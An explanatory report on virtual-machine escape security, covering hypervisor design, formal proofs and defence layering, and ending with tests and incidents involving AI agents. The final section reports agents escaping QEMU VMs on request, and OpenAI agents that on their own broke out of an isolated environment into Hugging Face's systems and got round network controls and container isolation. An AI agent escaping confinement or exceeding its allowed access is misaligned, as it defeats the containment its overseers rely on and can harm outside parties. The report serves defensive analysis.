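There is much better evidence that attackers avoid escapes because they have easier options. UNC3886 had the resources to use zero-days and still took login details from vCenter. Ransomware groups have attacked exposed services and misused Windows accounts. In each case, the attackers took control of hosts without breaking the isolation between guest and host.

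The Huntress case is a partial exception. The intruder used an exploit despite already controlling a domain administrator's account, which in some organisations would have been enough to manage the ESXi hosts. Huntress does not say why. The organisation may have kept its hosts separate from its Windows accounts, or running a ready-made tool may have been quicker than looking for a password.

This explanation works for company networks, where an intruder can often reach the management software. A public cloud customer normally cannot, and neither can a program deliberately confined to a guest with no network connection. An escape may be their only way out. The small number of known escapes in company networks is therefore poor evidence of how often attackers without that access would try to escape, or how often they would succeed.

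### Defenders may not notice

Defenders may also have missed some escapes. Companies commonly run security software inside their guests, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hypervisor Jackpotting, Part 3* points out that VMware has told customers its hypervisor does not need antivirus software and that VMware does not support using any. Huntress says an administrator can list the processes on an ESXi host that use the hidden channel, but the list does not include the malicious program's name. Finding the name requires a copy of the process's memory.

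The evidence also disappears easily. The backdoor that Huntress found is in a folder that ESXi clears when it restarts, and VMware told customers in 2025 that they had to restart their hosts to install the patches. An operator who patched promptly would have fixed the flaw but also deleted what may have been the only sign that someone had used it.

All this shows that an escape could go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that many have. The total is hard to estimate from the known cases without knowing what share of escapes investigators detect and report. Two known cases would suggest about four in total if that share is half, but about a hundred if it is one in fifty. No published evidence shows which is closer to the true share.

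### What companies and agencies leave out

There is little direct evidence that victims keep escapes secret, partly because an escape that is kept secret leaves no public trace. A company may say nothing because it doesn't want customers to know that an intruder controlled its hosts, or because it never found out. Huntress did not name the organisation it protected, but this is normal for such reports and doesn't show whether the organisation wanted secrecy.

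Failures by software makers and agencies to report attacks promptly are easier to document. Help Net Security noted that nobody shared details of the attacks when Broadcom disclosed the flaws in March 2025. SecurityWeek has reported that Broadcom failed to disclose attacks on a different VMware flaw. CISA took eleven months to mark CVE-2025-22225 as used in ransomware, even though public reports had already linked all three flaws to ransomware groups. Glenn Thorpe of the security company GreyNoise called relying on CISA's catalogue to decide what to patch "already a trailing indicator".

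## Design and formal proof: how much a smaller boundary helps

Operators who wait for reports of attacks will often hear too late, so containment depends heavily on how many flaws designers can rule out in advance. Two papers from the early 1970s still describe what such design can and cannot achieve. One shows that a correct hypervisor can keep control of a computer, and the other shows why that control is not enough to stop information from leaking out.

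### What the theory promises

In *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures* (1974), Popek and Goldberg asked which computers can support virtual machines. Lecture slides from UMass list their three requirements: a program must behave as it would on the bare machine, it must run nearly as fast as it would there, and the hypervisor must manage every resource.

Their central result is that a hypervisor can safely run a guest's kernel without privileges if every sensitive instruction is also privileged. A sensitive instruction reads or changes the state that controls the machine, such as the setting that determines which memory a program can use. When code without full privileges tries a privileged instruction, the processor stops that code and hands control to the hypervisor. Harmless instructions run directly, and the hypervisor checks each of the others and imitates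 its effect inside the virtual machine.

Intel's PC processors broke this rule for decades. When unprivileged code tried to turn off interrupts with one particular instruction, the processor left them on without signalling an error, so a guest kernel would carry on as if they were off. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* calls the theorem the most important result in computer science "ever to be persistently ignored". The guest mode that Intel and AMD introduced from 2005 solved the problem.

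The theorem guarantees that a sound hypervisor is possible on such a machine, but any particular hypervisor can still be unsound. Popek and Goldberg's model also left out input and output devices and interrupts, and it allowed a guest's timing to differ from that of real hardware. Many later escapes came through those gaps, including VENOM through a device, ITScape through interrupts and L1TF Reloaded through timing.

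*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed six ways it might. Some are obvious, such as writing a file for the owner to read later. The program could also encode data in the bill for its services. If the bill can be any whole number of cents from $1.00 to $11.23, there are 1,024 possible amounts, enough to carry ten bits per run. Or the program could switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program could detect the pattern from the machine's speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

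Total isolation, in which the program never calls any other program, would be enough to confine it. Lampson considered this impractical, because even a request for disk access or a pause while another program runs can carry a signal. Otherwise the operating system has to block every channel, and Lampson doubted that they could all be found rigorously in even a moderately complex system. The operating system can mask a covert channel by slowing the program down or adding false disk activity, or let some data leak and limit the rate. According to slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably, while closing the other kinds slowed it little.

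Lampson's program already holds the secret, whereas the attacker in attacks such as VMScape has to extract it from software that is not cooperating. Giving a guest no secrets therefore greatly reduces the risk from covert channels, but the host may still leak secrets of its own.

### Fewer devices and a safer language

Firecracker's developers began with crosvm, Google's emulator, and mostly deleted code. The paper *Firecracker* gives these figures for the result:

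| | QEMU 4.2 | Firecracker in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | More than 1.4 million | About 50,000 |
| Emulated devices | More than 40 | Network card, disk, serial port and part of a keyboard controller |
| Host system calls | Up to 270 | 24 permitted |
| KVM code underneath | About 120,000 lines | About 120,000 lines |

Firecracker has 96% fewer lines of code than QEMU, but both need KVM. With KVM included, the reduction is 89% (170,000 lines instead of 1.52 million). These counts exclude the parts of the host kernel that handle packets and disk blocks, and the developers acknowledge that relying on Linux for these jobs means trusting more code. Some parts of Firecracker itself are small enough to read in one sitting. The keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines, the serial port about 250 and the disk about 1,400.

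Leaving out a virtual device prevents escapes that depend on it. Firecracker has neither the floppy controller that VENOM exploited nor the graphics card that Cloudburst exploited. It gives guests a virtual disk instead of access to a host folder, which its developers chose for security because filesystem code is large and complex. VMware's history supports their reasoning, since attackers used its file-sharing code in 2007, in 2008 and again in the chain of vulnerabilities that Broadcom patched in 2025.

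Rust would have prevented VENOM's overflow, or at worst turned it into a crash. It would not have stopped VMware's path traversals, in which the code handled memory correctly but opened the wrong file. Rust also lets programmers suspend some of its checks in marked sections of code, and an emulator needs such sections to access a guest's memory directly.

Small programs also tend to grow. The 2020 paper lists PCI, the standard way of connecting devices inside a PC, among the features Firecracker omits. Later versions offer PCI as an option, and OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* records a flaw in it. A guest with root privileges could change a device's queue settings after the device had started, which could make Firecracker write outside the intended memory. The mistake resembles KVM's double fetch.

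An attacker might have been able to run code on the host this way, but only if other conditions were met, such as the guest running a custom kernel. AWS (2026) said that the flaw affected no AWS service and credited Anthropic with reporting it. Guests using Firecracker's default connection were safe. Operators who had switched to PCI, which made Firecracker faster but less secure, could switch back, but might lose disk and network speed.

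### A restricted process around the emulator

Anyone who confines a container has to allow whatever its programs might need. A trivial Linux program makes 15 different system calls, but a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needs 224. The emulator is easier to confine because it is a single program and its developers know what it needs.

Before the guest starts, Firecracker's jailer puts the Firecracker process in a nearly empty folder, hides the host's other processes and network connections from it, and takes away its privileges. The jailer permits the process only 24 system calls, with limits on their arguments, and 30 kinds of request to drivers, 22 of which KVM requires. These limits reduce what an attacker gains by taking over the process, but they do not remove any flaw from Firecracker.

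The ESXi process sandbox does the same job for VMware's device emulator, and real attacks have tested it more. Both Chaitin's escape in 2018 and the chain that Broadcom patched in 2025 needed an extra flaw to escape the sandbox. This means more work for attackers, although most of it falls on whoever first writes the exploit.

The confining program, called the jailer, can have flaws too. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes one that could make the jailer overwrite host files through a symbolic link, a file that points to another file.

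### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor puts a new kernel between the program and the host. Its developers wrote this kernel in Go, a memory-safe language, and it runs as an ordinary process. When a program inside asks to open a file or send a message, gVisor's kernel handles the request and makes its own, more limited calls to the host. An attacker who knows of a flaw in a Linux system call can no longer trigger it simply by making that call. The attacker has to find a mistake in gVisor, or find a request that gVisor translates into something dangerous.

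It is harder to say how much less of the host kernel an attacker can reach. The Firecracker paper cites research in which programs used fewer host kernel functions when virtualized than when run directly. But *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a 2020 comparison, found that Firecracker and gVisor both executed substantially more kernel code than ordinary Linux programs did. The amount of code executed is a poor measure of danger by itself, because a guest may have little influence over what that code does. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested exposure more directly and found that gVisor exposed only slightly fewer risky kernel features than a product built on Firecracker, but they counted every feature as equally dangerous.

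### Nitro's separate hardware

For its main cloud, AWS instead uses Nitro, a system that moves disk and network devices onto separate cards with their own processors. A security chip protects the host's firmware from tampering, and AWS describes the remaining hypervisor as "deliberately minimized and firmware-like". A guest's packets go to a card rather than through a Linux network stack on the host, so a flaw like PwnEscape should not give one ordinary Nitro guest a path to another. The cards run their own software, though, which could have other flaws.

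Nitro also limits sharing inside the processor. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, two customers never use the same core at the same time, so they do not share a core's own caches. The only exception is an early machine type, A1. Some smaller virtual machines share parts of the processor's largest cache, though not simultaneously.

These measures did not stop L1TF Reloaded from reading host kernel data on AWS, because the hypervisor used the same core as the attacker's guest. Even guests with separate network cards and cores have to share something with the hypervisor.

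### What the seL4 and SeKVM proofs establish

A formal proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tests, within a mathematical model of the program and the machine. People write a specification, an exact statement of what the code should do, and use a program called a proof assistant to check every step of the argument that the code meets it. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that usually only a limited part of a proof assistant can create theorems. A mistake in the rest may block a valid proof, but it should not let an invalid one pass.

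seL4 is a very small operating-system kernel that can also serve as a hypervisor. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C always do what the specification says. This rules out buffer overflows, use-after-free errors and many other mistakes. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 also stops one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. Drivers and device emulators run outside the kernel, so an attacker who takes over one of them gets only the permissions it already had.

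Li and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to existing software in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. Their system, SeKVM, moves the most sensitive parts of KVM into a core of about 3,800 lines of code. The core controls the second address translation for both the guests and the host's own Linux kernel. They proved that the core keeps each guest's memory private and unaltered even if an attacker controls the rest of Linux.

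With SeKVM, an attacker using an exploit like PwnEscape could still take over the host's Linux kernel, but should not be able to read other guests' memory from there. SeKVM is therefore more useful to a cloud customer worried about other guests on the same host than to someone who runs one untrusted program and wants to protect the host.

Both proofs depend on conditions that an operator has to check:

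| | seL4 | SeKVM |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Works as the model describes; the proofs do not cover timing leaks | The same, on Arm processors |
| Configuration | A supported processor and settings, one core, and no device that can write to memory unchecked | Guests encrypt whatever they send to disks and networks |
| Unverified code | Start-up code, some assembly code and, in the first proof, the compiler | Start-up code, and the rest of Linux, which can still stop a guest |

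Xen's SYSRET flaw shows why the hardware assumption matters. It arose because Intel's processors handled an error differently from AMD's. A proof based on AMD's description of SYSRET could have been correct, and an attacker could still have taken over every Intel host running the code.

### A proof in a commercial cloud

Until recently, no large cloud ran a hypervisor with a proof of this kind. Mulligan (2025) announced one in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025 and named seL4 and SeKVM among its inspirations. AWS made it generally available in June 2026 on machines with its Graviton5 processor, where it is always on.

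The engine is a small program that runs underneath the Nitro hypervisor. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the hypervisor still controls which guests are created and when they run, but can no longer access a guest's memory or processor state directly. It must go through the engine, which checks every request. The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust that leaves out the features that are hardest to reason about. The model and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December to 330,000 in June.

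Some of the specifications describe obvious behavior in great detail. For example, a virtual processor that tries to turn itself on must already be on, so the engine has to return a particular error, and nothing else in the system may change. The proof is useful because of this second requirement, which rules out side effects that a tester would not think to look for.

To prove that the engine does not leak private data, the engineers compare pairs of machines that have the same public value but different private ones. If an observer still can't tell the two machines apart after any step, that step has revealed nothing. A program that sets the public value to 1 only when the private value is 1 would make the machines distinguishable, and the proof would fail. The proof covers only what the model lists as visible to an observer, so a model without a cache would miss Spectre.

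Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. Mulligan's announcement said that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations", but Chong, Dockins and colleagues report in a 2026 conference abstract that the proofs cover only the main requests for managing virtual machines, guests' power controls, various utilities and some of the handling of memory errors and similar events. Proofs for PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller are still to come. Interrupt code has led to an escape elsewhere, as ITScape was in KVM's code for Arm interrupts.

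Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until they do, outsiders have to rely on AWS's claim that the specification describes the isolation customers need.

### Two barriers that each fail 5% of the time

Designers often combine barriers so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose each of two barriers fails against 5% of serious attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05). But if a single flaw breaks both, they always fail together, and the combined failure rate stays at 5%.

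Most real systems are probably somewhere in between. In the table, a common cause defeats every barrier in some fraction of attacks, and any other failures are independent. In every row, each barrier on its own fails 5% of the time.

| Attacks in which a shared cause defeats everything | Two barriers both fail | Three barriers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
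| 3% | 3.04% | 3.00% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, each barrier fails in about 4% of the remaining attacks, so both fail in about 1.16% of all attacks, 1% from the shared cause and 0.16% from separate failures. A shared cause behind only a fifth of each barrier's failures makes a breach more than four times as likely as it would be if the barriers failed independently. Adding a third barrier then hardly helps, and it would be better to work on the shared cause.

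The figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well. Attackers also choose their attacks deliberately, and once somebody has a reliable exploit, the barrier fails nearly every time until the operator patches it.

### PwnEscape and the kernel underneath

The Hacker News reported that Yibelo's company, pwn.ai, found no misconfiguration in Vercel's layered sandbox and considered it better protected than the industry norm. PwnEscape still worked because the flaw it exploited was in the host's networking code, and Firecracker had only passed the packets on as designed.

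Firecracker's barrier and the host kernel's were alternatives for this attack, so the attacker needed to get through only one. If each of two barriers independently fails 5% of the time, at least one fails 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²). Improving Firecracker strengthens its own barrier but not the kernel's. A jailer does not help either, because it limits which kernel operations the Firecracker process can use, and the bug is in how the kernel handles a permitted packet. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* said the bug "undercuts defence-in-depth sandboxing".

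The Firecracker paper defended trusting the kernel by citing a study in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, which is mostly the code that Firecracker needs. PwnEscape's flaw was in code that handles every packet a guest sends. The packets that triggered it were unusual, so the statistic may still be a fair guide to accidental failures. It is a weaker guide to attacks, because an attacker can choose to send unusual packets through frequently used code.

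Vercel's hosts were whole machines rented from AWS. Nitro's hardware separated those machines from AWS's other customers, but Vercel's own customers shared the Linux kernel that Vercel ran on each machine. Rival cloud companies also share kernel code, since most large ones run on KVM, which is part of Linux. If a customer spreads work across two such clouds for safety, a single flaw in KVM may weaken both barriers.

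### Why escapes could become very rare

The best reason for optimism is that enforcing isolation takes little code. SeKVM's core has about 3,800 lines, less than 0.3% of the size of QEMU. Designers can keep adding devices and management features outside such a core, so new features no longer have to enlarge the code that everyone must trust. Mistakes in those features will not expose another guest's memory as long as the core controls the address tables.

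Proof also catches the kind of mistake that KVM's reviewers kept missing. In Zapscape, a change broke an assumption that other code relied on, and a proof assistant rejects a proof when that happens. If AWS extends its proofs to interrupts and devices and keeps them up to date, a software escape from that engine would require an error in the specification, the compiler or the model of the hardware. Such errors happen, but there are far fewer places to look for them.

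OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported in November 2026 that an automated system had found 948 flaws in unproved Linux code that could give an ordinary program greater privileges. The run, which also generated patches, cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Many of the flaws would be useful to an attacker in a container, but an attacker in a microVM would usually have to take over a host process before using them. The findings are therefore a strong argument for a boundary that exposes less of the kernel, and the patches will make the kernel safer for everyone who installs them.

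Operators can close some processor leaks if they accept the drawbacks. According to the Firecracker paper, AWS turned off hyperthreads on the machines that ran its Lambda service. This, combined with clearing the L1 cache, should have stopped L1TF Reloaded. AWS also replaced each Lambda microVM after at most 12 hours. The attack took longer than 12 hours on average on Google's cloud, although an attacker who got back onto the same host might not have had to start again.

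### Why some flaws will probably remain

The first objection is that customers want fast disks, network connections, graphics processors and the ability to run virtual machines inside virtual machines. Firecracker's main principle was to leave things out, but it still added PCI as an option, which introduced a serious flaw. A provider that refuses such features will lose customers to one that offers them. The core can stay small only if none of these features needs direct access to what it protects, but fast devices usually need some access to a guest's memory.

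Hardware is the harder problem because every current proof assumes that the processor matches its model, and researchers have found exceptions nearly every year since 2018. Processor makers do not publish their full designs, so outsiders cannot build a complete model, and a new processor may invalidate existing models. Even a flawless processor would have covert channels, because customers who share a machine also share its heat, power and time. Firecracker's developers say that they do not address attacks that use power or temperature and that anyone who adopts Firecracker must plan for them separately.

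Cheap automated searching can also help attackers, who need only one flaw that the defenders have missed or not yet patched. The 948 flaws were in one of the most closely studied programs in the world, and OpenAI found that stronger models discover more of them, which suggests that a single search misses some.

On present evidence, better design can probably make it very rare for a guest to take control of a host or a neighbour, at least where operators use a small, formally verified core and install updates. There is much less reason to expect better design to make slow data leaks between customers who share a processor as rare. The unverified systems that most people use today will be exposed to both risks for years, since a proof for Graviton5 does not protect a host that runs ordinary KVM.

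An operator who wants to confine one program has better options than a public cloud does. The program may need no network, nested virtualization or other tenants, and it can run on its own machine with no secrets on it. That comes close to the total isolation that Lampson thought impractical for a shared computer. But someone will want to read the program's output, which is also a channel out of the machine. A thousand bytes of output can carry 8,000 bits, enough for 31 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

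## Tests and incidents with AI agents

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to try next. Many people run agents in virtual machines so that they can install software and run code without endangering the host. An agent that tries to escape has an advantage over most attackers, because its operator has already let it run any code in the guest.

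Artem Dinaburg tested how well such a setup would hold and reported the results in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2026. The company had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, through a joint project to help maintainers of open-source software.

### Three rounds against QEMU and one against Firecracker

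The target was the kind of QEMU/KVM virtual machine that Dinaburg would normally use to confine an agent. It ran on Dinaburg's development computer, which had an AMD Zen 3 processor and ran Debian 12, an older Linux release that still receives security fixes but otherwise changes slowly. Dinaburg told the agent it was playing a security game and would win by reading a particular file on the host. After each of the first two rounds, Dinaburg updated more of the host's software.

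| Round | State of the host's software | Flaws the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Kernel still vulnerable to Januscape, a flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier | One known flaw, Januscape | Host crashed after about an hour |
| Second | Newest kernel that Debian 12 offered | Two known flaws in libslirp, a networking library | Escape |
| Third | The same, with QEMU and libslirp rebuilt from their developers' latest code | Three new flaws (in QEMU, KVM and libslirp) and one known flaw in KVM | Escape |
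| Firecracker | Not described in detail | Known flaws in the Linux kernel | Host crashed, no escape |

In each round against QEMU, the flaws were unpatched for a different reason. In the first, Dinaburg had not installed the latest kernel. In the second, Debian 12 still supplied an old version of libslirp, although the library's developers had fixed both flaws. One of those fixes had no CVE number, so nothing marked it as urgent, and Dinaburg did not know that the computer used libslirp. In the third, three of the four flaws had no fix when the agent found them. Debian's kernel lacked the fix for the fourth because nobody had recognised that bug as a security flaw.

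The last round against QEMU took about 12 hours, and much of the agent's work in that time led nowhere. It found four flaws that it did not use in the end:

| Where the flaw was | Known or new | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| CUPS, the host's printing service | Known, but not fixed in Debian 12 | AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can reach |
| QEMU's display code | New | Dinaburg ran the virtual machine without a display |
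| QEMU's handling of a device queue | New | The agent could only crash QEMU or do limited damage with it |
| libslirp | New | It was less reliable than the KVM flaws and needed a suitable service on the host |

In each of the first two rows, an ordinary precaution made a flaw useless for the agent's purpose without removing it. The attempt on the printing service was closer to a network attack than to an escape, because the agent reached the service over a connection that the guest was allowed to use.

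Firecracker kept the agent from reaching the file, but the host crashed. A crash matters much more to a cloud provider than to someone testing a single agent. Dinaburg thought the agent might have escaped with more time, but still called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target". The post does not give the length of this run.

An agent's failure to escape is weak evidence that a virtual machine is secure. The flaw behind PwnEscape, which became known later, was so old that the kernel under Firecracker almost certainly contained it during Dinaburg's test. The agent either did not find the flaw or did not see how to use it.

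### Were there three escapes?

Trail of Bits wrote that the agent escaped three times, but the evidence supports only two escapes, because the first was a crash. No code from the guest ran on the host as the agent intended, and the agent did not read the file. Dinaburg had "no doubt" that the exploit would have worked after further revision. This is plausible, since Kim had already won Google's prize for a full escape with the same flaw. But much of the difficulty of an escape is in turning a crash into reliable control, and the agent had not done that. In a real attack, the crash would also have cut the agent off and alerted the operator, whereas in the test Dinaburg restarted the computer by hand.

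Dinaburg started the agent on the host and gave it a remote login to the guest, expecting that failed attempts would crash the virtual machine. The agent was therefore already running on the computer it was supposed to break into, which gave it a chance to cheat. Dinaburg accepted the risk because the computer held nothing important and a finished exploit could be checked for cheating. The post does not describe such a check or say whether the agent learned anything about the host from outside the guest, such as the exact versions of its software. An attacker confined to the guest would have to work these out or guess them.

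The model behind an agent usually runs on a server elsewhere and sends its commands into the virtual machine, so a crash of the guest would not erase the model's record of what it had tried. Dinaburg's setup was realistic in that respect, but it unrealistically put the program that relayed the commands on the target host.

The host also ran with Linux's software protections against processor flaws turned off. This probably made little difference to the result. The agent noticed the setting and tried to read host memory through processor flaws, but the method was too unreliable to use, and none of the four flaws in the final chain was in the processor. The test cannot show whether those protections would have stopped a better attempt.

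A cloud host would also have been a different target. Libslirp, which had flaws in both successful rounds, is convenient on a personal computer because it gives a guest network access with little configuration, but a host that sends packets through Linux's TUN/TAP interface does not need it. The KVM flaws in the last round are more worrying for other operators because so many clouds use KVM, but the post does not say which clouds would have been vulnerable. It also does not say what privileges the agent ended up with, or whether Dinaburg had confined the QEMU process as its developers recommend.

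The largest gap is that no human experts attacked the same machine with the same information and time, so the test does not show how the agent compares with them. Skilled people might also have managed the second round, because both flaws were public to anyone who read libslirp's list of changes. The third round is stronger evidence of the agent's ability, because finding three new flaws in well-known software and combining them with a fourth in about 12 hours would be remarkable for a human team. Dinaburg also tested only one computer and did not report how often the agent would succeed if it started again from the beginning.

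Outsiders can confirm that some of the flaws were real, because the developers of KVM and QEMU have fixed them. Readers have to rely on Dinaburg's account for the claim that the agent combined the flaws into a working escape.

### Dinaburg's reasons and the replies

Dinaburg mainly argues that an ordinary virtual machine has too large an attack surface. To be useful, an agent must be able to exchange files with its operator, download software and often show a screen, and each of these needs host code that the guest can reach. For example, the flaw in QEMU's display code could not be exploited if the virtual machine had no display.

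The resulting advice is mostly familiar. Operators should use a small virtual machine monitor such as Firecracker, give the agent only the access it needs, and keep logs and watch them. Dinaburg adds that they should limit how long an agent can work and give it a fresh environment each time. A limit of a few hours would have prevented the last escape, at least in that run, but not the first crash. An agent given a fresh virtual machine also loses little progress if its notes are kept elsewhere.

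Dinaburg also recommends moving to a distribution that delivers updates quickly, but new versions bring new flaws. Red Hat's older release was immune to Virtunoid, for example, while the newer one was vulnerable. Slow distributions were a reasonable compromise when few attackers could exploit an obscure flaw soon after its repair. If an agent can do so in an afternoon, the known flaws in a slow distribution become more dangerous relative to the undiscovered ones in a fast one.

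The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agreed with Dinaburg and introduced the conclusion with "It won't work". Several commenters on the post blamed the setup instead. One argued that an environment with network access should not be called a sandbox. Another doubted that the agent would have had much success without online security research. The second objection is reasonable, because the agent did download source code and research papers. But a model may already have learned a good deal about QEMU and KVM in training, so removing network access would probably slow the agent down rather than stop it.

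Another comment quoted Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer, as saying that one of the new flaws was in a feature "only needed for Windows XP/2003", which he thought QEMU's developers should retire. This supports the argument about attack surface. It also suggests that developers could remove old features that hardly anyone uses instead of giving up on virtual machines.

The title of Dinaburg's post claims more than the test showed. Two escapes from an "off-the-shelf VM" are good evidence that such a VM is not enough, as the body of the post says. But they are not evidence that no virtual machine can contain such an agent, especially since Firecracker contained it in the same series of tests.

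### People and a model in the search for PwnEscape

Dinaburg only set the goal, updated the software and restarted the computer. The search that led to PwnEscape also used an OpenAI model, but people did much more of the work. According to Yibelo, humans led the research, chose the questions, designed the workflow and judged what counted as evidence. The model analysed source code, explored possible attacks and challenged the team's assumptions.

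The team built a separate program that ran several investigations at once and recorded ideas, failed experiments and results. The record matters in a long search because a model that loses track of its earlier failures may repeat them.

| | Trail of Bits test | PwnEscape |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose where to look | Mostly the agent | People |
| Who analysed the code | The agent | Mostly the model, under human direction |
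| Who judged the results | The agent during the search, Dinaburg at the end | People |
| Time | About 12 hours for the last round | Three days to the first flaw, longer to the takeover |
| Target | A personal computer | A commercial service, and copies of it in a laboratory |

The times are not comparable because the targets were so different, but PwnEscape shows that a good question from an expert can save a lot of searching. Yibelo's team asked whether the kernel might change a packet after checking it, which directed the model to a small part of a very large program. Nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without the model, or whether the model would have produced the question on its own. Yibelo's company also sells automated security testing, so it benefits if readers think well of combining experts with models.

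### Which boundary gave way at OpenAI

In both of those projects, people had asked for an escape. In July 2026, without being told to, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's final technical report describes agents gaining full control of the virtual machine around their container, but no escape from that virtual machine to its host. After outbound network controls blocked one of these agents, it reached the internet through a flaw in a package service that the sandbox was meant to use.

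OpenAI afterwards required microVMs for this kind of work and had its own models attack the new defences. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported escapes from hardened virtual machines in those tests. According to Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), OpenAI had supplied source code, configurations and material on known flaws for the tests.

An attacker who starts with that material saves a lot of time, so this kind of test is better at showing whether a way out exists than how quickly an outsider would find it. Knowing whether one exists is usually more useful to a defender.

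### Cheaper attempts

AI mainly reduces the human work needed to attempt an escape. Until recently, a serious search for one took people with rare skills weeks or months, which is one reason so few groups tried. An agent can make an attempt overnight, and an operator can run many agents at once.

Trail of Bits did not publish the cost of its test, but other figures give some idea. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,270 for each flaw that could give a program greater privileges. Containers are a weaker boundary than virtual machines. In March 2026, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues built 18 container escape tasks from known weaknesses for *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, and found that many attempts cost about $1. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later solved every task at least once.

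Neither figure is the price of a virtual machine escape, which usually needs several flaws and a reliable way to combine them. The cost of an escape depends on the chance of success as well as on the price of each attempt. In the earlier example of an unclaimed prize, each escape cost a human team $375,000 on average. Suppose instead that an agent's attempt costs $2,000:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average number of attempts | Cost of one escape |
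|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 500 | $1,000,000 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the cost of many cheap attempts can add up to an expensive escape. Even so, an agent can fail nearly every time and still cost less than a human team. An agent that succeeded once in 50 attempts would cost just over a quarter as much as the team.

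The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. But copies of one model may all overlook the same flaw, in which case a hundred attempts would find little more than ten. Running more attempts would then help less than using a different model or, as in the search for PwnEscape, asking a better question.

Agents also reduce the work of adapting an attack. The tools that Huntress found worked only on the ESXi builds listed in their table. If an agent can examine the target host and adjust the exploit, attackers no longer need to prepare such a table, and an unusual version or configuration would protect its owner less than it used to.

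### Less time to install a fix

Attackers need time to turn a published fix into a working exploit, and operators have relied on that delay. The first two rounds of Dinaburg's test suggest that it is shrinking. The agent built its exploit for Januscape within about an hour. The exploit did not work properly, but Trail of Bits knew of no public exploit that the agent could have copied.

Suppose attackers learn of a flaw only when its fix appears. The number of days on which they can attack a host is then the time the operator takes to install the fix, minus the time they take to write the exploit:

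| Operator installs the fix after | Days exposed if the exploit takes three weeks | Days exposed if it takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 30 days | 9 | 29 |
| 90 days | 69 | 89 |

Faster attackers make only a modest difference to an operator who takes three months to install a fix, because that operator was already exposed for most of that time. The change is greatest for careful operators. In this example, someone who installs every fix within a week used to be safe from such attacks and is now exposed for six days per flaw.

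Many operators cannot act that quickly because they depend on somebody else to package the fix, as Dinaburg did in the second round. A rule to install all security updates does not help when the distributor has not recognised a change as a security update.

OpenAI was also late in patching its own systems. During the July incident, its agents found a recently published flaw in a machine's Linux kernel and adapted an existing exploit to gain greater privileges on the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, reported that CISA has since added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The agents used the flaw to leave a container, not a virtual machine, but the same delay in patching a KVM flaw would have been just as useful to them.

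### Defenders can run the same search

People who maintain or operate a hypervisor can use the same models, often with better information than an attacker because they know the exact configuration. They can also search new code before releasing it. They gain more from each discovery because a fix permanently protects every host that installs it, while an attacker who finds a flaw in KVM can use it on some hosts for a while.

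In Dinaburg's last round against QEMU, the agent found eight flaws. By the time the post appeared, developers had fixed four in their latest code, and the others had been reported and were awaiting fixes. OpenAI's tests of its own defences had a much wider effect. They uncovered a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026), and several widely used programs, including Node.js and Python, have since received patches. OpenAI has set aside computing power to run such tests continuously.

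If developers keep searching the same code with the best available models, they should eventually run out of flaws that those models can find. An attacker with the same models would then find nothing either. Developers would have to keep searching, though, because they keep adding code and a stronger model may find flaws that earlier models missed. Whoever gets that model first has a temporary advantage, which is a good reason to give it to the maintainers of important software before anyone else.

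Finding flaws faster also does not speed up the rest of the process. Somebody still has to check each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, release it, package it for each distribution and install it on the hosts. Releasing, packaging and installing a fix can take far longer than writing it, as happened with the KVM flaw that Amazon's engineers found and the outdated hypervisor in arrakis.

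AI may help write and test patches, as it did in OpenAI's search of the kernel. But many reports arriving at once can overwhelm a small group of maintainers, and restarting a busy host is inconvenient however good the patch is. Attackers don't have to do any of this work. Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU and libslirp by hand rather than wait for Debian. Rebuilding by hand is practical for one computer but not for a company with thousands of hosts.
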